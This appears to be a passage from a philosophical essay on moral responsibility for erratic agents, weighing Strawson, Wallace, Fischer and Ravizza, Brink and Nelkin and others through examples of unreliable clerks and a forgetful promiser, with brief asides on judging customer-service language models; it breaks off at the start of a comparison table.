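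Human performance seems the better comparison for deciding what customers may expect from a model, although her example of a home for people with impaired memory seems to favour comparing models with each other. Visitors to the home can remember appointments well, but they adjust to the residents and don't take offence when one of them forgets a visit. If the home put a resident with severe memory loss in charge of giving out medicines, however, the families would insist that someone else do the job rather than lower their demands. A model that answers customers is also doing a job that has its own standard, and a customer who was promised a refund has no reason to care how other models perform. Comparing models with each other is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether something is wrong with a particular model.

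Models differ from the drunk society in two more ways. Members of that society all have the same weakness and make demands of each other, whereas the demands on models come from humans, with human memories and human losses. The drunks' limits are also natural, while companies can change how reliable their models are. By Hieronymi's own argument, a demand for improvement is more reasonable when somebody can bring it about. Here that is mostly the developer, or the shop that decides whether to use the model at all, so holding models to a low standard would not have to mean holding the developer or the shop to one.

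The class of models is also an unstable standard of comparison, because companies keep adding to it. A model that is ordinary when it comes out may be unusually bad two years later, even though it hasn't changed. Human memory and self-control stay roughly the same, which is one reason Strawson could speak of "normal" adults without specifying a period.

Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) objects to what it sees as an assumption behind Strawson's exemptions, that moral responsibility requires capacities typical of neurotypical adult humans. It follows Stephanie Jenkins, who argues that this assumption reduces disabled people and animals to mere dependents and leaves no way to question its idea of what is normal. The objection is strongest for people, because those who are exempted for differing from the majority lose their standing with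 others. But it also shows that choosing a comparison class already decides part of the moral question.

### Objections to the argument

In *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, Heyndels reviews the 2020 book in which Hieronymi first set out this reading. He finds the book plausible and original but too brief, and complains that it says little about the many earlier discussions of Strawson's argument. He also doubts that it will persuade incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out responsibility. They can accept that people will never give up resentment and still ask whether resentment is justified. Hieronymi, like Strawson, answers that one can justify particular reactions within the practice but not the practice as a whole. Heyndels agrees that this is what Strawson meant, but thinks it needs a much fuller defence.

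Heyndels also objects to how Hieronymi treats things that have no will. She uses "excuse" for every case in which we were mistaken about the quality of someone's will, including cases where there turns out to be no will, as when the supposed person was a puppet. She also says that our demands stay in place when we excuse. Heyndels points out that these claims conflict, because nobody goes on demanding goodwill from something once they know it is a puppet. He would rather not speak of excuses in such cases. Whether language models have a will is a separate question, but if they don't, the same would apply to them, and lower demands would be as misplaced as high ones.

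Russell's complaint that Strawson confused being abnormal with being incapable also applies to the outlier reading. Everyone in the drunk society is normal, but they might all be unable to do what responsibility requires. Hieronymi can reply that they are able to meet the demands they actually face. This reply works for memory and self-control but is less convincing for people who could not understand moral reasons at all, since they may be unable to meet any demand, however low.

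The most damaging criticism came from the philosopher Rajendra Prasad in 1995, and Strawson accepted it. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, recovered the exchange from a volume that most writers on Strawson had overlooked. Prasad counted three conditions that make reactive attitudes inappropriate, one for the first group of pleas and one for each subgroup of the second. He then set out Strawson's argument roughly as follows:

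1. If any of the three conditions holds, reactive attitudes are inappropriate.
2. The truth of determinism would not imply that any of the three holds.
3. So the truth of determinism would not imply that reactive attitudes are inappropriate.

The conclusion does not follow, because determinism might itself be a fourth condition that makes the attitudes inappropriate. Strawson could make the argument valid by adding the premise that only the three conditions can do this. But that premise assumes that determinism can't, which is what he was trying to prove. In his reply, Strawson said that Prasad had shown "conclusively" that the argument was "either invalid or question-begging".

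The same gap appears if one replaces determinism with erratic conduct. Suppose Clara knew the policy, nobody pushed her, she was under no strain, and she is neither a child nor ill. None of Strawson's pleas applies to her, but it does not follow that resenting her is appropriate. Having no stable pattern of conduct might itself be a reason for exemption, and his list can't rule this out.

Strawson's reply also said directly what responsibility requires, and De Mesel extracts six conditions from it. The three negative conditions are that no overwhelming compulsion, external or internal, made the agent act, that he did not lack the material or mental resources to do otherwise, and that no insuperable obstacle took away his opportunity. The three positive conditions are that he knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences.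 De Mesel suggests that excuses correspond roughly to failures of the positive conditions, and exemptions to failures of the negative ones. In his view, the list adds to "Freedom and Resentment" by stating when people are responsible, while the reactive attitudes explain why they have the idea of responsibility at all.

On this list Anna has an excuse, because she was able to decide correctly and her wrong answer was not a choice based on her beliefs. If the mention of a lawyer really leaves Bert unable to apply the policy, he lacks the mental resources for those letters and is exempt for them alone. To judge Clara, one would have to find out whether she could have followed the policy on the days when she ignored it, and her record doesn't show that. None of the conditions depends on what is usual, so one can apply them to a particular act without first deciding whether to compare the agent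 with clerks or with other models. A model that gives the right answer nine times out of ten seems, at least in one sense, to have the resources to give it the tenth time. It is much less clear that the model ever chooses on the basis of beliefs and preferences.

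## Wallace on wrongs not done and powers not possessed

To judge Clara, the clerk who sometimes ignores the refund policy, we have to know whether she could have followed it on the days she didn't. Strawson's lecture is little help here, because he never explained which abilities a responsible agent needs. R. Jay Wallace tried to do so in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). On his account, an excuse shows that the agent breached no obligation, while an exemption shows that the agent lacks certain powers, which makes it unfair to hold them to the obligation at all.

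A single case makes the differences between Wallace and his critics easier to see. On Monday Tom promises to drive his neighbour Ruth to an eye clinic at seven on Thursday, and he means it. On Thursday he gets up at six after a bad night, starts mending a radio, and doesn't think of Ruth until nine. He is horrified and goes round to apologise. Over the past year Tom has kept forty of his sixty promises, and neither he nor his friends can find anything the other twenty had in common. He gets angry when people break their promises to him.

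### Obligations that govern choices

Wallace starts from what it is to hold someone responsible. As Russell (2011) explains in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, Ruth holds Tom responsible if she holds him to a moral expectation she accepts. She need not feel resentment when he breaks it, as long as she believes it would be appropriate to. Wallace limits the reactive attitudes to resentment, indignation and guilt because he thinks only these respond to the breach of an obligation. Strawson had included gratitude, so Wallace's theory explains much less of what people lose when others stop expecting anything of them.

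Wallace then argues that moral obligations govern choices, not bodily movements or outcomes. Tom's obligation rules out choosing to leave Ruth stranded. If he made no such choice, he "did not really violate the moral obligations we accept after all", and it would be unfair to blame someone who has done nothing wrong.

On Wallace's account, all the usual excuses work this way. A man who was pushed, or whose arm jerked in a spasm, did not act. Someone who broke a vase inadvertently, by mistake or by accident did act, but he did not choose to break it. Coercion and duress are harder to explain this way, because the agent does make a choice. Wallace answers that a cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint chooses to hand it over rather than be shot, and that this choice may be morally permissible even though simply giving away the employer's money is not.

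Tom never chose to leave Ruth waiting. Wallace's theory, taken strictly, therefore implies that he breached no obligation at seven o'clock, though Ruth will think he did. A defender of the theory can look for an earlier choice to blame him for. Tom knew his record, and perhaps he considered setting an alarm and decided not to bother. But an alarm may never have crossed his mind either, and then the defender will find only a series of earlier omissions, none of which Tom chose.

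Futter (2003), in *Involuntary Consent*, accepts Wallace's general account of blame but thinks that cases of carelessness refute the requirement of a choice. Some duties extend over time and demand continuous care, and people blame each other for neglecting them without first finding a bad decision. Futter distinguishes violating a duty from failing to fulfil one, which requires only that the agent "miss the mark". If Tom promises to turn up on Thursday, he seems to take on a duty that he can fail to fulfil in this way, since he can't keep the promise merely by avoiding bad choices. The objection is especially damaging for erratic agents, because so much of what people hold against them is failure to act.

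### Having a power and using it

Exemptions depend on what Wallace calls the powers of reflective self-control, which are the powers to grasp and apply moral reasons and to regulate one's conduct by them. Small children and people who are insane lack these powers, so it would be unfair to demand that they meet moral obligations. Wallace treats hypnosis as a temporary exemption because someone can also lose the powers for a while. He says the same about imaginary cases in which a scientist implants a motive in someone's brain, provided that the motive disables the person's self-control. Implanting a motive isn't enough, because television and friends often do that too.

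The most important point for erratic agents is that these powers are general. A pianist who plays a wrong note can still play the piano, and Tom can likewise have the power to keep promises on a morning when he doesn't use it. Wallace thinks it can be fair to blame people who have the powers even if they were unable to exercise them differently in the actual circumstances. He needs this claim to show that responsibility is compatible with determinism. If determinism is true, everyone who fails to use a power was bound to fail on that occasion, so his view requires that this kind of inability not exempt anyone.

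Tom therefore isn't exempt. He understands what a promise is and why Ruth was relying on him, and he has regulated his conduct by that understanding forty times in a year. One lapse is almost no evidence that he lacks the power to do this, since people who have it lapse too.

Russell objects that having a general power doesn't give anyone control over how they exercise it on a particular occasion. Wallace replies that requiring such control would concede the argument to those who think determinism rules out responsibility. That explains why he can't accept the requirement, but as Russell says, it doesn't explain why it is fair to blame people who lack that control. Tom's case illustrates the worry, because whether his memory works on a given morning seems hardly up to him. He has some indirect control through alarms and notes, but he has to remember to use those too.

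In a review of Wallace's book, Fischer (1996) raises a related problem about hypnosis, which Wallace describes as disengaging a person's powers of self-control. A person still has a disengaged power but can't access it, and Wallace holds that responsibility requires only having the powers, not the opportunity to use them. So it is hard to see why hypnosis should exempt anyone. If it does, perhaps everyone who acts without reflection in a deterministic world should be exempt too. Tom's powers were also disengaged, in a sense, while he was absorbed in the radio.

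Fischer himself thinks that responsibility depends partly on the history of the behaviour. This would distinguish the two cases rather well, since another person's interference caused the hypnotised man's behaviour, while Tom forgot because of his own habits. But it would also mean that we can't decide whether an agent is exempt just by listing the agent's powers.

### What a long run of failures shows

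Gary Watson doubted in 1977 that there is any real difference between failing to use self-control and not having it. Suppose two men each take another drink, though both know they should refuse it. We say that one could have resisted and the other couldn't. Watson asked why the man who could have resisted didn't. If he changed his mind about what he had reason to do, he wasn't weak-willed. If he was unable to resist, he is no different from the other man.

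Smith, in *Gary Watson*, replies that this asks for too much. The man acted irrationally, and all we can say about his state of mind may be that he had a capacity and failed to use it. Smith adds that the difference between the men is real, and explains it by comparing ways things might have gone. Someone with the capacity succeeds in possibilities close to what actually happened, such as one where his attention shifts slightly, while much more would have to be different for someone without it to succeed.

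If Smith is right, a long run of failures is evidence about how close the agent was to succeeding, but it has to be read together with the successes. Tom's forty kept promises suggest that he came close on Thursday, particularly if he kept some of them after equally bad nights. Had he broken all sixty, with a sincere apology each time, it would be hard to believe that he had the power and happened not to use it on sixty occasions. (How many failures are too many is a question for the theories of reasons-responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza, and Brink and Nelkin, have developed.)

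Successes can also be misleading. Kelly points out in *What Is an Excuse?* that a person may conform to morality out of self-interest. If Tom had kept only the promises that suited him, Ruth could learn little from his record about his ability to act on moral reasons.

A power that works only in some settings is harder to classify. Bert, the clerk who always fails on letters that mention a lawyer, has the power to apply the refund policy but lacks the power to apply it to those letters. And if we describe powers narrowly enough, everyone who fails lacks the power to succeed in exactly those circumstances.

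Kelly turns this into a dilemma for Wallace. If the powers are very general, his theory can't accommodate a competent person who is under severe stress or has a narrowly focused pathology. If they are narrow, sceptics can say that any wrongdoer may have lacked the relevant one. Normal people have blind spots and "some erratic patterns in their psychological dispositions", and Kelly thinks nobody can reliably tell an unexercised capacity from an incapacity. Wallace allows some selective exemptions, but Kelly finds these hard to reconcile with his claim that simply possessing the powers is what counts.

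Kelly is probably too pessimistic about Bert. Bert's limitation recurs, and his manager can say in advance which letters he will get wrong. An inability to remember promises on a particular Thursday, after a bad night, with a radio on the table, is a description made up afterwards to fit the failure, and it predicts nothing. It seems reasonable to recognise a narrow incapacity only when it recurs and can be identified without already knowing the outcome. By that test, Bert's general power has a gap, and nobody has found one in Tom's.

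The test is of little use when nobody can repeat the occasion, as with Tom's Thursday. An engineer can give a language model the same request many times and see how often it answers correctly. But frequent right answers would show a power to produce them, which may not be the power to grasp moral reasons that Wallace has in mind.

### Good intentions that fail

Sliwa, in *The Power of Excuses*, argues that Wallace's theory of excuses covers cases where nobody needs an excuse. Suppose a murderer drugs you, wraps your fingers around a gun and pulls the trigger. You didn't kill anyone, so you have nothing to excuse. If a villain will kill your child unless you compliment his ugly sweater, you are permitted to lie, so you have a justification. The theory also has no place for someone who does wrong and has an excuse for it. Sliwa's example is a witness who gives in to police intimidation and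 testifies falsely against an innocent person. The threats were not bad enough to make this permissible, but they still give the witness some excuse.

When someone does wrong, we can normally infer that they lacked a morally adequate intention at that moment. On Sliwa's account, an excuse blocks this inference by showing that something else went wrong, such as a false belief, a slip of the hand or a loss of self-control. For example, an exhausted man who snaps at a colleague may still have intended to stay polite, even though that intention had stopped controlling what he did. Weakness of will can't be an excuse, because it involves giving up the intention, as when someone who meant to take only one slice of cake calmly decides to take a second.

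So Tom's case would be very different if he had remembered Ruth at half past six and decided that the radio was more fun. He would have abandoned his intention to drive her, and the forty other promises he had kept wouldn't help him. According to Sliwa, saying "it was out of character" only expresses confidence that there must be an excuse, without being one itself, and few people would have that confidence in Tom.

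As things were, Tom resembles a man in one of Sliwa's examples who stirs poison into a friend's tea, reasonably believing it to be sugar. There is nothing wrong with intending to sweeten tea or to mend a radio. But the poisoner loses his excuse if he took the packet from the bathroom cupboard without reading the label, and Tom may have been careless in a similar way. (A stricter reading of the account would be worse for him, since the intention he formed on Monday never turned into an intention to set off at seven.)

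The more Tom insists that his memory is unreliable, the harder it is to explain why he took no precautions. Sliwa makes this point about someone who blames caffeine withdrawal for snapping at a colleague. If missing one cup of coffee has that effect on him, he ought to keep instant coffee at home.

According to Sliwa, someone with a good excuse still has something to make up for. If your friend's favourite mug slips out of your soapy hands, you should apologise and perhaps replace it, even though you were being careful. Tom likewise owes Ruth an apology and probably the taxi fare. This seems right, and it counts against Wallace's theory, which implies that a fully excused person wronged nobody.

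Sliwa reserves that conclusion for exemptions. If someone gives away your secret during a psychotic episode, he harms you but does not wrong you, because he had no obligation to keep it at the time. Wallace agrees that exemptions remove the obligation as well as the blame. Yet the colleague who missed the meeting during a manic episode will probably want to apologise when he is well, and neither theory easily explains what he would be apologising for.

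### Excuses as limits on fair blame

Kelly also thinks that people can have an excuse for something that was actually wrong, but she doesn't look for a good intention behind it. She thinks an act is wrong if one couldn't justify acts of that kind to the people they affect, but that whether the agent deserves blame depends on how reasonable it was to expect them to do the right thing, given the obstacles they faced. Kelly compares this with the law on compensation for harm, under which a victim can have a valid claim against someone who meant well and did his best.

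On this view Ruth can ask whether remembering was too much to expect of Tom, without settling whether he could have remembered. Nearly everyone sometimes has to keep a promise after a bad night, so she may fairly blame him. If he had a brain injury that made remembering any appointment exhausting, compassion would be more appropriate than full blame, even if he could have managed it with enormous effort. He would lose some of that sympathy if he had caused the injury by doing something he could reasonably have avoided.

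Kelly's account allows for degrees of excuse, which Wallace's general powers do not readily provide. But it works best when we can identify an obstacle, and inexplicable lapses like Tom's have no apparent one. Unless somebody finds an obstacle, his friends have no particular reason for compassion, and he is more blameworthy on Kelly's account than on Wallace's.

Kelly also counts more responses as blame than Wallace does. Besides resentment, they include lowering one's expectations of a person, when this expresses moral criticism of them. Ruth may decide, without anger, never to ask Tom for a lift again. Kelly would call her decision blame if she thinks his unreliability reflects badly on him. If she merely needs to get to the clinic on time, it is only a precaution.

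### Hearing a demand and making one

In 1987 Watson argued that whether an agent is exempt depends on whether we can intelligibly address a moral demand to them. It makes little sense to demand goodwill from someone who can't understand the demand. Tom understands it immediately, as his apology shows, so Ruth can still reproach him however many promises he breaks.

Wallace and Watson might disagree about a man who understood every reproach but could never act on one. Wallace would exempt him because he lacks the power to regulate his conduct. But if understanding is all that matters, one can still address a demand to him. Watson could reply that a demand makes no sense when the person cannot meet it, which would bring him much closer to Wallace. Smith thinks that Watson's 1977 view, which relies on normal powers of self-control, is essentially the same as Wallace's.

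Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, argues that a responsible agent must be able to hold himself and others responsible, a requirement he thinks Wallace left out. Wallace allows that Mr Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*, could be a responsible agent although he can't feel resentment or guilt and so can't hold anyone responsible, including himself. Russell compares a woman, Jill, who has never felt fear, with a man, Jack, who has no moral feelings. Jill can identify dangers and talk about them, but they don't stand out to her as they do to other people. Jack can follow moral rules and predict what will happen if he breaks them, but breaking them doesn't bother him. Russell concludes that Jack is both less sensitive to moral considerations and less motivated to act on them.

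The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji disagrees. He thinks someone could lack the capacity to hold people responsible and still meet every requirement for being responsible. Jill's case is compatible with his view. She can avoid most dangers by thinking about them, so her lack of fear may make her worse at avoiding danger without making her incapable of it. If Jack is calm and methodical, he might keep more promises than Tom does.

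Tom meets Russell's condition, because he feels guilty about Ruth and gets angry at people who let him down. Suppose instead that he had shrugged when she told him about the clinic. Wallace's verdict would be the same as long as Tom still had the two powers, but Russell's would depend on whether Tom was capable of guilt at all. Ruth would probably resent the shrug more than she resented the lapse, and that would be a mistake if Tom were like Jack. But a single shrug can't show that someone is incapable of guilt, any more than one forgotten promise shows that he is incapable of keeping his word.

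## How much irregularity amounts to incapacity

One forgotten promise does not show that Tom is unable to keep his word, but it is hard to say how many would. Wallace's account of general powers does not settle this, because a person can have such powers and still fail to use them. Theories of reasons-responsiveness are meant to give a more exact test of whether an agent had the powers that matter, based on both what he did and what he would have done if the reasons had been different.

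Fischer and Ravizza developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They reject two simple standards. Strong responsiveness requires that the agent would recognise every sufficient reason and act on it. Nobody meets this standard, and if responsibility required it, weak-willed people could never be to blame. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation, however extreme, in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it, and almost anyone passes that test.

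Their own standard lies between the two. It separates receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is acting on them, and it is much stricter about receptivity. They apply it to the "mechanism" behind an act, meaning whatever process in the agent actually produced it, such as deliberation or habit. The mechanism must be the agent's own, and it must meet two conditions:

- Across a range of possible situations with sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason. These situations have to form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons have to be moral ones.
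- In at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and would do otherwise because of it.

### Gaps in what an agent recognises

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, use the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 to explain why a pattern is needed. She would have seen that a price of $5 million was too high, but not that a price of $6 million was. Her response to the $5 million price shows that she can recognise a reason not to buy, but the two responses together make her ability look very strange. Unless something makes sense of them, she isn't responsible even for buying the ticket at $50. Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing the agent afterwards to find out whether she has an explanation.

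A clerk who refuses to take back a coat after forty days but would accept it after fifty looks odd. He might, however, explain that the shop runs a clearance in the eighth week and accepts any return then. Interviewing him matters because a pattern can look unintelligible merely for lack of information. Relying on an interview also means that Fischer and Ravizza's theory sets no numerical threshold for regularity. They say that everyone makes some mistakes, and that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgement.

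Todd and Tognazzini think the pattern condition gives the wrong answer when an agent has one blind spot. Tony can see that slapping Jessica or Brian would hurt them and that this is a reason not to do it. Inexplicably, he can't see your pain as a reason not to slap you, and he slaps you to amuse a friend. The condition seems to give the wrong answer whether or not his pattern of recognition is intelligible. If it is, the condition implies that he is responsible for slapping you, though he could not have recognised the reason against it. If it isn't, the condition implies that he isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, though he knows why he shouldn't.

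One possible reply is that anyone who can recognise some reasons of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. Extending the claim to reasons of every type would rule out blind spots altogether. Suppose a friend admits that he should have kept a promise to Jim, but says he can't see why he should have kept one to Jill. He is probably being obstinate, or was lying about Jim. Todd and Tognazzini find this reply appealing, but point out that the problem returns if Tony is blind to a whole type of reason, such as everyone's pain. They would rather add the condition that there is some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it.

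With this condition, the theory has sensible implications for the clerks who make few mistakes. Anna got a few letters wrong but would probably get them right on another day, so she could have recognised the reasons she missed. If Bert can't see that the policy applies to letters that mention a lawyer, he isn't responsible for getting those wrong, but he is still responsible for all the others.

### The man who would leave home only in a fire

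The theory requires much less regularity in acting on reasons than in recognizing them. Suppose that Clara, who follows the refund policy on some days and ignores it on others, always knows what the policy requires. Her recognition is then perfectly regular, and she sometimes acts on it, so Fischer and Ravizza would hold her responsible for all her decisions, however chaotic they look. If her grasp of the policy instead comes and goes for no apparent reason, she fails their test, even though her conduct would look exactly the same to a customer.

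Fischer and Ravizza require so little here because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele attacked this idea with the example of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years, despite his family's urging and many incentives. He has just missed his daughter's wedding. The one thing he fears more than going out is a raging fire, so if his house had been burning that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Fred therefore passes the test, but Mele doubts that he is responsible for staying at home.

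Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answer that Fred is responsible but not necessarily blameworthy. They use "responsible" to mean an apt target for reactive attitudes, which doesn't imply that anyone should actually resent him. They would not blame him, assuming he isn't responsible for having the phobia. But they insist that he differs from someone whose urges are genuinely irresistible, or whose brain another person is controlling, because neither has any control.

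So Fred would have an excuse for missing the wedding, not an exemption, which is an odd thing to say about a man who has been indoors for ten years. Fred does differ from a man with electrodes in his brain, but one could also describe the difference by saying that Fred has very little ability to go out and the other man has none. Fischer and Ravizza come close to this when they suggest that someone's need for such a drastic incentive could help us work out how blameworthy they are.

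Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, reject the weak requirement entirely. They compare it with the legal scholar Stephen Morse's argument that an addict's cravings can't be irresistible, because the addict would resist them with a gun to his head. Kant made a similar argument about a man who would control his lust if threatened with the gallows. Brink and Nelkin see no reason to suppose that someone who can resist an urge under threat of death can also resist it on an ordinary evening. They also ask why, if anyone who can react to one reason can react to any other, the same shouldn't hold for recognising reasons. A person who could recognise one moral reason could then recognise every other, which Fischer and Ravizza don't believe.

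The objection seems right. What a person does in a fire is poor evidence of what he can do at a wedding. Brink and Nelkin suggest that when fear hinders someone, we should look at how she copes with fears of a similar kind and size. By that standard, Fred's record over ten years is evidence that he is incapable, which counts in favour of excusing him.

### Competence and a fair opportunity

Brink and Nelkin assess the agent as a whole rather than a mechanism. A responsible agent needs what they call normative competence, which consists of a cognitive ability to recognise wrongdoing and a volitional ability to act accordingly. A person can have one without the other. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, survived an explosion that shot an iron bar through his skull. Before the accident, people had credited him with an "iron will", but afterwards he had great difficulty doing what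 he judged he ought to do. Severe depression can have a similar effect by making someone too listless to act.

A competent agent can still be in a situation that gives her no fair chance to do the right thing. Someone who drives a getaway car because a gang has threatened her family may have excellent judgement and self-control, but Brink and Nelkin say she lacks situational control. They treat competence and situational control as parts of one requirement, that the agent must have had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.

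Responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees. Brink and Nelkin's standard is moderate responsiveness, meaning that when there is sufficient reason to act, the agent regularly recognises the reason and conforms to it. They deliberately leave "regularly" vague and admit that there is a wide range between always and once. Unlike Fischer and Ravizza, they require regularity in acting on reasons as well as in recognising them. If Clara always knew the policy but could only occasionally bring herself to follow it, she might well fall short of this standard.

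Brink and Nelkin also borrow a distinction from Mele that is useful for people who know they are unreliable. A drinker may conquer a craving by resisting it, which takes willpower, or circumvent it by pouring away his alcohol and avoiding his old drinking companions, which mostly takes foresight. Tom can't use willpower to remember Ruth's lift while he is mending a radio, because she isn't on his mind, but an alarm would remind him. If he knows that he forgets a third of his promises and has an alarm clock, he has a better opportunity to keep the next one than his memory alone would give him.

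Brink and Nelkin describe exemptions as "comparatively global or standing excuses", and sort all excuses by how much conduct they cover, how long they last, and whether the obstacle lies in the agent or in the situation. Failing to notice that you are standing on someone's foot is a brief excuse that covers very little conduct, while childhood lasts for years and covers almost everything, though less each year. Other cases are mixed. A phobia may last a lifetime but affect only one kind of choice, while dementia caused by dehydration may affect every choice for a day.

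If that is right, no particular number of failures turns an excuse into an exemption. As Bert's failures accumulate, his manager learns that his difficulty with lawyers is lasting, but not that it extends to other letters. Clara's failures could mean that a plea on her behalf would have to cover the whole job. Her manager still has to decide, yes or no, whether to let her handle refunds, but he can limit that decision to refunds and go on trusting her to lock up the office.

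### Degrees of responsibility and degrees of resentment

Degrees of responsibility cause trouble for response-dependence, the view that a person is responsible because reactive attitudes such as resentment are appropriate. Brink and Nelkin believe the opposite, that resentment is appropriate because the person is responsible. In 2022 Shawn Wang argued that response-dependence must be false because responsibility comes in finer degrees than resentment does. Carty (2025) sets out Wang's argument and replies to it in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*.

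Wang imagines that Heru and Henry both steal from Ann, and that the thefts are equally wrong. Heru is slightly less morally competent than Henry, so he is slightly less responsible. But Ann can't resent him slightly less, because human emotions respond only roughly to differences in competence. She would resent an adult more than a child for the same theft, but the difference between Heru and Henry is too small to affect her resentment. If the same resentment is appropriate toward both men but they are not equally responsible, responsibility must depend on something other than appropriate resentment.

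Carty agrees that responsibility has fine degrees but denies that emotions are so coarse. Carty cites, for example, research on fear, which finds that small differences in how an animal or person is disposed to react correlate closely with the size and speed of a threat and the distance to safety. Carty's main example is childhood. Building on Strawson's remarks about parents, Carty argues that parents make many fine adjustments over the years in how much a child's good or ill will matters to them. The child becomes partly responsible by becoming, to the same degree, an appropriate target of resentment and gratitude.

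This shows that there are many grades of resentment between none and the full amount. It is less convincing about Heru and Henry. Parents notice the difference between a child of four and a child of seven, but Wang already accepts that people can notice differences that large. A parent probably couldn't say how much more resentment was appropriate this week than last week, although the child has presumably become a little more competent. Carty claims only that fine differences in concern can sometimes produce matching differences in the attitudes, which is enough to answer someone who says they never can. A theory on which responsibility always matches appropriate resentment seems to require a stronger claim, unless the appropriate amount can be more exact than anything people feel.

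For erratic agents the problem is also practical. If one friend keeps ninety-seven promises in a hundred and another keeps ninety-five, nobody will resent the second friend's lapses two per cent more. A written record would show the difference without explaining it.

### What ten trials can show

Even a very competent agent fails sometimes. Sripada (2019), in *The Fallibility Paradox*, imagines Fei, who performs a thousand trials of the Stroop task, where the word "red" might appear in blue ink and the subject has to respond to either the word or the ink colour and ignore the other. Fei tries equally hard every time and gets 996 trials right. People typically make errors on 5 to 10 per cent of the trials where word and ink disagree. Rewarding accuracy lowers the error rate, but almost nobody completes a long session without a mistake, and very high stakes can make people worse. A likely cause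 is random noise in the brain, which occasionally leads to a wrong decision.

Sripada argues that reasons-responsiveness theories have to hold Fei responsible for her four errors, since her mental processes were extremely reliable on every trial. Sripada thinks this is wrong because she was powerless to prevent rare errors. On Sripada's own view, people are responsible for acts that express what they care about, which Fei's errors plainly didn't. Fei's defenders could instead say, as Fischer and Ravizza did about Fred, that she is responsible for the errors but not to blame for them. This seems a natural way to treat Anna too. She can correct the refund letter and apologise for it without anybody resenting her.

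So a competent agent can fail, and a record of failures matters only insofar as it distinguishes a competent agent from an incapable one. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, argues that responsibility depends on the capacities a person has when he acts, and that his history matters as evidence of them. If a man shot his friend after days of drinking and taking barbiturates, his drinking and drug use are a reason to suspect that he could not respond properly to reasons at the time of the shooting. A clerk's file is evidence in the same way, and with some assumptions we can calculate its strength.

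The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that a new clerk is either competent, and lapses on 2% of letters, or incapable of applying the policy, and gets 50% wrong, as a coin would. His manager gives him ten letters, and he gets one wrong. The wrong letter could be any of the ten, so the probability of this result is:

- if he is competent, 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 0.167
- if he is incapable, 10 × 0.5 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.0098

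Dividing 0.167 by 0.0098 gives about 17, so one lapse in ten favours competence by 17 to 1. If he gets three wrong, there are 120 ways to choose which three, and the probabilities are:

- if he is competent, 120 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁷, or about 0.00083
- if he is incapable, 120 × 0.5³ × 0.5⁷, or about 0.117

Three lapses in ten therefore favour incapacity by about 141 to 1, but two favour it by only about 3 to 1. The evidence shifts so quickly because a lapse is twenty-five times as likely from the incapable clerk, while a correct letter is only about twice as likely from the competent one.

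These ratios measure the evidence from the ten letters alone. If the manager knew beforehand that ninety-nine in a hundred new clerks are competent, three lapses would leave the odds at 141 to 99, only slightly in favour of incapacity. The calculation also assumes that the lapses are independent. If the clerk had a fever and made all three in the same hour, they would be much weaker evidence of incapacity than three separate lapses.

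The result depends heavily on how often a competent agent is expected to lapse. If competent clerks lapsed on 10% of letters instead of 2%, three lapses in ten would favour incapacity by only about 2 to 1. The choice between 2% and 10% depends partly on whether the agent is compared with, for example, experienced clerks or the shop's language model, which gives one customer in ten the wrong answer. Measuring how often a model fails would not settle how often a competent agent can fail.

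### The liar who fails half the time

Suppose a salesman called Viktor has ten conversations with customers and lies only in the five where a lie would earn him a commission. By the same arithmetic as before, five lapses in ten favour incapacity by more than 300,000 to 1. But Viktor is capable of honesty and lies for money, and his customers have good reason to resent him.

The arithmetic was correct, but it compared only two possibilities, both of which treat the failures as random. It left out the possibility that Viktor lies whenever lying would earn him a commission. Ten coin flips would produce his exact sequence of lies and truths once in 1,024 attempts, but that sequence is what we would expect if he lies for commissions. Taking into account when he lied, as well as how often, the evidence therefore favours dishonesty over incapacity by about a thousand to one. This works only if we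 can tell which conversations offered a commission without first checking where he lied. Otherwise, we could invent a motive to fit any sequence.

Changing Viktor's reasons would be an easy way to test this further. If he learned that his employer was recording the calls and would dismiss anyone who lied, he would presumably tell the truth. A man who lied at random or under a compulsion would keep lying about as often as before.

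Failures that follow reasons are therefore strong but not conclusive evidence against incapacity, because the agent must also be able to recognise moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require this, so Viktor would fail their test if he responded to commissions and threats but could not see anything wrong with lying. Some evidence suggests that psychopaths have trouble telling moral rules from conventions, and Brink and Nelkin think some psychopaths may be legally responsible without being morally responsible.

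Viktor also raises a difficulty for Brink and Nelkin, because he conforms to his reasons for honesty only half the time. That is hardly regular, so their definition of moderate responsiveness might seem to exempt him. They can't intend this, because they insist that responsibility depends on having a capacity, not on using it. We can better distinguish Viktor from Fred by asking how much their reasons would have to change before they acted differently. A notice that calls are being recorded would be enough for Viktor, while Fred stayed at home despite ten years of incentives to leave and would go out only in a fire. The smaller the change needed, the harder it is to believe that the agent couldn't have done better.

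### Three places to draw the line

A rule for erratic agents could exempt anyone who fails at least one time in four. It could follow Fischer and Ravizza and exempt agents when the reasons they recognise form no intelligible pattern. Or it could follow Brink and Nelkin and exempt agents who lacked a fair opportunity to do better. The three rules give different results for most of the agents described so far.

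| Agent | Failure rate | Intelligible pattern | Fair opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who fails rarely and at random | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable |
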